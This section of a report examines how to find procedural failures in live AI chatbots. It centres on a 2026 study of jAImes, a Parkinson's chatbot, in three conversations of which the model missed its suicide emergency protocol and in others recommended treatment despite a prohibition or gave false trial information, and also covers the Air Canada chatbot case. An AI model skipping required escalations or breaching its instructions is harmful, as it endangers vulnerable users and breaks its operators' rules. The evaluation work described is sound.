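Live services avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but nobody has marked the correct answers in advance. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to find failures in jAImes, a free chatbot that a German Parkinson's foundation offers on its website. Claude Sonnet 4.5 talks to the user, and a second model, Mistral Small 3.2, uses 221 selected documents to answer medical questions.

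jAImes had a required pathway for emergencies. Its system prompt lists triggers, such as suicidal thoughts or a sudden deterioration. If one occurs, the chatbot must respond supportively, direct the user to emergency services at once and give no further advice. The prompt also forbids it to diagnose, suggest doses or recommend changes in treatment.

The study covers all 2,035 conversations from 11 November 2025 to 20 March 2026. Most were short, and 42% had only one message. The researchers looked for failures in two ways.

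First, another model, Mistral Medium, rated every conversation and flagged 212 for human review. Users' negative or mixed feedback added 12 more. One researcher read these 224 conversations and passed 45 to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical events:

- In three conversations, a user expressed suicidal thoughts and jAImes did not follow the emergency protocol properly.
- In one, it gave false information about a clinical trial.
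- In one, a safety filter cut off the exchange after what looked like an attempt to manipulate the chatbot.

In two of the suicidal conversations, jAImes gave emergency contacts but otherwise fell short of the protocol. In the third, a user recently diagnosed with Parkinson's expressed suicidal thoughts, and jAImes offered no crisis contacts or support. This is a missed escalation in the strict sense, because the instruction was in the prompt and the model did not follow it.

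Nobody was monitoring the conversations as they happened. Mistral Medium rated them only after the study period had ended, and the researchers could not contact the user because the service is anonymous. They strengthened the protocol in March 2026, and the new version gave the intended response when they replayed the user's conversation. However, other parts of the system had also changed by then, and one successful replay is weak evidence of how the protocol would handle different wording.

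Second, the neurologists read 100 conversations randomly chosen from the 1,803 that Mistral Medium had rated "good". Four contained critical errors (4%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%), all concerning drugs. In one, jAImes recommended memantine for Parkinson's dementia, which the neurologists considered inappropriate. That may have been a deviation as well as a medical error, since the prompt forbade treatment recommendations. In another, it confused two Parkinson's drugs, which was a factual error rather than a deviation.

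### Why the study gives no total rate

Applied to all 1,803 conversations, the second result's 4 percent would be about 72, with an interval of 29 to 177. Lange and colleagues warn against combining this result with the five flagged events, because the two reviews drew on different groups of conversations and examined them differently. Neurologists read every conversation in the random sample but only 45 of the 224 that people reviewed in the first search. Mistral Medium rated 232 conversations below "good", so at least eight of those had no human review.

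A total would also combine very different faults. Misstating a researcher's employer, which was part of the clinical-trial error, would count the same as silence after a suicidal message.

Calculating how often jAImes missed escalations requires knowing how many conversations should have triggered the protocol. Lange and colleagues report three failures but not how many emergencies jAImes handled correctly. It failed every time if there were only three emergencies, but a tenth of the time if there were 30. The random sample of 100 conversations contained no missed escalations, but the true rate among the "good" conversations could still be as high as 3.7%.

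The system's developer and the foundation's president are among the study's authors. The two neurologists who judged the critical events had no financial or other ties to either organisation, so this conflict of interest probably had little effect on those findings. jAImes was released to the public without a formal safety test, although clinicians had tested it informally for six months without finding any of these failures.

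Lange and colleagues searched two medical databases up to August 2026 and found no earlier study that monitored the conversations of a public, unsupervised health chatbot while in use. The largest comparable review they cite covered over 307,000 calls, but in a voice service that clinicians supervised.

### Customer-service incidents

Companies already use agents on regulated calls. *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) describes an agent that prescreens Medicare callers for eHealth, a US insurance agency. An eHealth executive says there are "very strict rules" about what anyone may say in these conversations. A company in this position could publish how many calls it checked and how many broke a rule. JourneyBench's developers do not report what share of their own live calls broke a rule.

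Court cases are a poor substitute for data from live services. The most cited is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled against the airline.

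The case established who pays for a chatbot's mistake, but it is weak evidence about deviation from procedure. It isn't clear that the chatbot used a language model, and there is no sign that it had a procedure and left it. It told a customer about a policy that didn't exist, which is closer to a factual error than to a skipped step. Lawsuits also overrepresent mistakes of this kind, because customers notice when they are refused a promised refund but may never find out that a chatbot failed to mention a required letter.

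### Comparison with human staff

Borkakoty and colleagues point out that τ-bench and τ²-bench have no human baseline, and CXBench has none either. Without one, these benchmarks can't show whether an agent that skips a required step in one call out of five is better or worse than the people it replaces. In one of the few direct comparisons, three clinicians did far better at emergency triage than the best model. That result concerns judgement more than skipped steps, and it may not hold in call centres, where staff work quickly and follow scripts.

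A company can measure its own baseline fairly cheaply, since many call centres already record their calls. It could take 200 calls handled by staff and 200 handled by the agent, match them by type of request, and have the same reviewers apply the same checklist to both. If staff skipped a step in 20% of their calls, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.5 points either way. That is precise enough to show whether the agent is much worse, but not to settle a difference of two or three points. Rare emergencies would need a separate sample, because 200 ordinary calls might include none.
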